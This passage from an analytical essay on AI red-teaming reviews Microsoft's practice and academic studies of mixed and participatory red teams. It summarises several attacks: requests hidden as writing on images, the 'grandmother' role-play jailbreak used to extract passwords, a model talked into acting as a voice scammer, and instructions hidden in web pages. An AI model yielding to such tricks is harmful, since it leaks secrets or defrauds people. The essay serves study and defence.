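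There is good reason to test a model before anyone builds on it, and its size helps determine what to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that larger models generally know more about cybersecurity and about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while a small model may know too little to need testing on those subjects. Size also affects which attacks are worth trying, because a large model may understand a harmful request in an encoded form that a small one cannot read.

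In one operation, Microsoft's team found that a model that takes both images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the same sort of request appeared as writing on an image. Any product that passes users' pictures to that model could inherit the weakness. Some faults may come from deliberate tampering during training. Microsoft has published research on detecting such backdoors in models with public weights, along with a scanner.

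Neither kind of test can replace the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that products that share a model can be open to very different attacks. A jailbreak that works on the bare model may therefore fail against a product with good filters. A product can also have weaknesses that the bare model lacks, as with the email assistant, whose most serious weakness came from the memory and tools around the model.

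### How much counts as the system

Some critics think even testing the whole product is too narrow. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teamers now concentrate on flaws in models and neglect the people and organizations around them. They would extend red teaming to seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They call this macro-level red teaming, and they call testing the model micro-level red teaming. They also propose a meta-level effort to coordinate the two and look for risks that arise when models, users and institutions interact.

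Majumdar and colleagues object to waiting until a company has built something before red-teaming it, because by then the most consequential mistake may already be part of the plan. Their red team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI at all, and at retirement what happens to the stored data and to people who relied on the system.

Minnich's team usually joins a project just before release, when it can report a dangerous permission but has little chance to question whether the product should exist. But in advice to others on the podcast in 2025, she said agents should not replace specialised software that does one job well, and urged great caution about using them in medicine and national security.

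Majumdar and colleagues propose a framework but do not test whether it finds more faults. They acknowledge that it would be hard to coordinate and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. The framework would also stretch the term "red-teaming", which critics already find too broad. A red team with two or three weeks probably does more good by attacking the finished product than by reviewing its business case. Their proposal for feedback between the levels is easier to adopt, since it only requires a company to use what its testers find. For example, if testers discover that a chatbot can delete records, the company can give its next chatbot a read-only account from the start.

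## Which harms to look for, and who can recognise them

Anyone can recognise deleted records as damage, but safety harms are harder to see because the product works as its developers intended and the damage comes from what someone reads. Minnich's examples of safety harms on the Azure Security Podcast in 2024 included bias and abusive content. For Bullwinkel and colleagues, security harms include data theft and attacks on the model itself, such as overloading an AI service until it stops responding. Their safety categories, which include violence, self-harm and child abuse content, come from work with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

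Minnich introduced the safety harms as things that "speak to reputational harm". A red team that took this literally would have the wrong priorities, because the phrase describes harm to the company, not to the user. The team might put a rude reply that goes viral ahead of bad medical advice to one person, which may never become public. Her other remarks suggest that she cares mostly about users. She worries, for instance, that training data from the internet contains less about marginalised groups than about white men, so models make more mistakes about those groups, "where it really counts".

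### One technique, two kinds of harm

Microsoft's course advises red teams to test safety and security together because the two often overlap. Minnich's examples show how one trick can cause either kind of harm. On the podcast, she described a well-known jailbreak in which the user asks a model to play a late grandmother whose bedtime stories explained how to make napalm. In the course, she tries the same approach on a model that guards a file of passwords. The model first tells a harmless story, but reveals the passwords when she asks more specifically for a story about the file.

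Bryan said on the podcast that security problems lead to safety problems "and potentially vice versa". For example, an attacker who hides instructions in a web page could make an assistant insult its user. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that illustrates the reverse. The testers assured a language model that its words would hurt nobody, and it agreed to act as a scammer. They then connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice so that it could hold a spoken conversation. The weakness was in the model's safety training, but a victim could lose money or have their identity stolen. The team's proof of concept shows that such a system is feasible, but they report no trial to measure how many people would fall for it.

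### A chatbot and a user in distress

Bullwinkel and colleagues record both kinds of harm under the same five headings, as the table below shows for two cases. Where possible, they take the techniques from two public catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit, one for attacks on computer systems in general and one for attacks on AI. The team recommends starting with the last heading, impact, when planning, by deciding what damage the product could do and then working back to how it might happen.

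| Heading | Automated scam | User in distress |
|---|---|---|
| System | A state-of-the-art language model | A chatbot built on a language model |
| Actor | A scammer | A distressed user |
| Techniques | A jailbreak, with speech software added | Role-played conversations of several turns |
| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | Improper safety training |
| Impact | Financial loss or identity theft | Possible harm to the user's mental health |

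In the second case, the testers played a person who had lost a loved one, a person who wanted mental health advice and a person who intended self-harm, and studied the replies without attacking the system. A refusal is usually the safe reply to a request for weapon instructions, but it could be a bad reply to someone in despair. Most security engineers aren't trained to tell good replies from bad ones in these situations, so the team was writing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines set out situations to act out, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and possible harms graded by severity. They were unfinished when the paper appeared, and the paper does not report how well the chatbots did.

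The scheme fits this case awkwardly. Bullwinkel and colleagues classify the role-play as "defense evasion", a security term for getting past safeguards, although a grieving user is not trying to get past them. The scheme includes ordinary users, but its terms for what they do still come from the study of attackers.

### Why ordinary users matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when an attacker and an ordinary user receive the same harmful content, the ordinary user's case is "probably worse". They argue this only briefly, but there are good reasons for it. The ordinary user didn't ask for the content and may believe it, and many others are probably entering similar prompts. The attacker expects the content and can often find something similar elsewhere. This reasoning applies to bad advice and to stereotypes, such as those the team looked for when it tested an image generator for gender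 bias. It doesn't apply to weapon instructions, because the person who worked to extract them is most likely to use them.

Testers who only play attackers may also spend their time on the wrong subjects. In *STAR*, a Google study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) sorted conversations by topic, taking between 3,000 and 4,000 from each of three red-teaming exercises and from a collection that users of a real product had flagged for undesirable behaviour. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the flagged conversations but only 0.4% to 1.3% of those in the red-teaming exercises. The gap suggests that people told to break a model talk to it about different things than its customers do, but it does not measure missed harms, because many of the flagged replies may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

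### Older work under a new name

Minnich sees safety testing as a continuation of older work, partly because she used to work in content moderation at Twitter. She said on the podcast that the two jobs overlap in what people care about, what they have to identify and what kinds of models they build to catch it. She also recognised the arms race in which developers train a classifier to detect jailbreaks, users change their wording, and the developers have to adapt again.

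Moderators mostly judge posts that somebody has already written, whereas a red teamer has to imagine what a model might write and then get it to do so. A former moderator is trained to recognise harmful content, but that training doesn't necessarily help them get a model to produce it.

### The argument for a mixed team

Minnich's staffing advice follows from the variety of harms. People tend to notice the problems their experience has prepared them for, so a team of similar people will share blind spots. On the podcast she recommended bringing together policymakers, lawyers, linguists, content moderators, machine learning researchers and engineers, and security specialists of all backgrounds. She mentioned that her own team included a social engineer, someone skilled in manipulating people. In the course she adds privacy and biological safety, and says that "no one discipline can cover all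 the risks". Minnich herself has a first degree in biology and a doctorate in computer science, according to Microsoft's Ignite speaker page. Her colleague Westerhoff, who studied cognitive neuroscience, said on Microsoft Research's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* that this background first helped her with attacks on chatbots, which involve a lot of social engineering and manipulation.

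The advice combines two claims. The first is that some harms take professional knowledge to judge, as when only a doctor can tell that a plausible dose is dangerous. The second is that people who have lived with a prejudice will notice forms of it that others miss. A company could accept the first and hire specialists without acting on the second.

The limits of automated judges support the first claim. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that language models are good at simple scoring, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In several operations, the team had to ask experts to assess replies that neither it nor a model could evaluate. Even outside these fields, an automated judge depends on somebody's decision about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared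 eight ways of scoring harmfulness on identical replies. The choice of scorer and cutoff could change the measured success rate of attacks and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust. The experiments were small, using two attacks and English prompts from one dataset.

Microsoft's language tests are more ambiguous. The team tested its Phi-3.5 models for safety failures in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Developers had done the later stage of training, including safety training, only in English, yet the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages "surprisingly well". But all four languages are plentiful online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that rarer languages need further study, so the result doesn't settle whether a company can manage without many linguists. They also point out that translating a test is not enough, since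 what counts as harmful differs between cultures. A model that refuses every translated insult could still repeat a local slur that English-speaking testers hadn't thought to include.

The most direct support comes from Bryan, who said that when other groups within Microsoft joined some operations, they found things and thought of harms that the red team had not considered. He gave no examples or numbers. The groups' backgrounds may explain their success, but any newcomers might also have found something.

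### Whether background changes the findings

Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea more directly. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make a Google model break one of its content rules. When the target was hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group carried out half the attacks and outsiders the other half. Both members and outsiders also rated the results, and members were more sensitive to the harm. The researchers claim a benefit from matching people to the targeted group only for judging replies, not for provoking them. Greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, but they argue that the people affected have a better claim than others to decide what demeans them.

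In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what such people notice. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to those from universities in Seoul, and asked them to make chatbots express this prejudice. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced or seen. Across 81 replies, the harmful behaviour they identified most often was an implicit assumption that regional universities were worse, which they marked 35 times. They marked another 27 instances in which a chatbot described real discrimination as a plain fact, without criticising it. A scorer looking for insults could easily miss both. The participants rated 14 replies as too ambiguous to judge.

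Several participants believed that outsiders could not have asked such penetrating questions. They may be right, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. It also found that after a single 45-minute session, participants thought less well of their own group and were more conscious of stigma, although their personal self-esteem held steady. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that red teams need mental health support and ways for operators to step back from disturbing material. These protections matter even more if a company recruits people specifically to provoke abuse directed at themselves.

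A company might try to simulate a mixed team instead. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated attacker that writes prompts in the character of different people. With personas of professional red teamers, its success rate rose by about 45%, to 16%. With personas of ordinary users, the rate was lower than with no persona, though the prompts were more varied. Playing ordinary users is still useful because it can expose failures that nobody was trying to cause. The researchers warn that their personas fall far short of real expertise and lived experience, and can themselves be stereotypes.

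The instructions testers receive may also explain what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed only the attacker's brief. They rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and launched 22,500 attacks on five models. Briefs that named the harm very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Briefs with examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that explicitly defined the harm led to fewer. The attackers were AI models, so the effect on people may be larger or smaller. Still, if two groups at Microsoft found different harms, their briefs might explain some of the difference that Bryan attributed to diversity.

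These studies provide better evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they judge a model's reply than that backgrounds affect what people can get a model to produce. None of the studies compares a mixed team with a uniform team given the same product, brief and time, which is the comparison needed to test Minnich's argument. Mixed teams may also be uncommon. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, none of whom had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people in or close to red teaming in China. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only one was a specialist in risk and crisis management.

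### Responsibility and time

Putting safety and security in one team could blur responsibility. If the red team examines everything, a company's lawyers, policy staff and engineers may each assume somebody else has decided which harms are acceptable. Microsoft addresses this by limiting the team's role. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it only identifies risks, while product teams develop the remedies. Westerhoff compared her team to an indicator light on a car, with other groups measuring the problem and acting as the mechanic. This division makes clear who fixes a problem, but not who may decide to ship a product with a known one. Bryan said the team's findings help decision makers settle how much risk the company will accept, which implies that those decision makers have the final say.

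Minnich sat on a Black Hat panel about this division of labour in August 2024. The panel's abstract, *AI Safety and You* (Black Hat, 2024), describes safety as a responsibility of every organization that builds or deploys AI, not just of academics and governments. Before the event, Goodchild interviewed its organiser, Nathan Hamiel of Kudelski Security, for *Ensuring AI Safety While Balancing Innovation* (2024). Hamiel argued that an insecure product is not safe to use, that security professionals would take on more safety work because it is close to what they already do, and that a company cannot blame its model's supplier for harm to its own customers. He also said that nobody can start on the human harms before dealing with the technical ones. The distressed-user case counts against that order, because a chatbot can fail a suicidal user even if it never leaks a password.

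An attendee's post for the software security company Mend.io, *Black Hat 2024* (2024), briefly summarises the discussion without saying who held which view. According to the post, the panellists expected people to get round any guardrail and wanted models to learn right from wrong for themselves. Minnich's advice puts more emphasis on limits outside the model, but the panellists' approach makes sense for dangerous text, which no permission setting can prevent.

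Time is a more serious problem than responsibility. Eight types of harm, four languages and two kinds of user make 64 combinations. A team would have to test more than four a day to cover them all in the 15 working days of a three-week operation, even without repeating tests to allow for random outputs. Bryan conceded that covering everything would be "a pretty massive task" and advised teams to concentrate on the risks of the particular product. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model poses far more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. Bryan also said that many product teams at Microsoft test their own features before the red team arrives.

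These are sensible ways to save time, but they bring back the problem of blind spots. Somebody has to choose the main risks before testing begins, and a team of similar people may leave out of its plan the same harms it would have missed in the replies. Feffer and colleagues similarly call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". A mixed group is therefore most useful during planning, when a linguist or a doctor can add a category of harm in an afternoon.

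Microsoft has since looked for such people outside the company. In his 2026 announcement of the External Red Team Alliance, which thanks Minnich among others, Siva Kumar wrote that many of the most serious failures take specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. The alliance has two parts. One gives unrestricted funding to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). This funding supports independent research but adds nobody to a particular Microsoft test. The other part is a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages, cultures and technical fields who can join operations directly. The announcement gives no example of a harm these specialists found that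 the internal team had missed.
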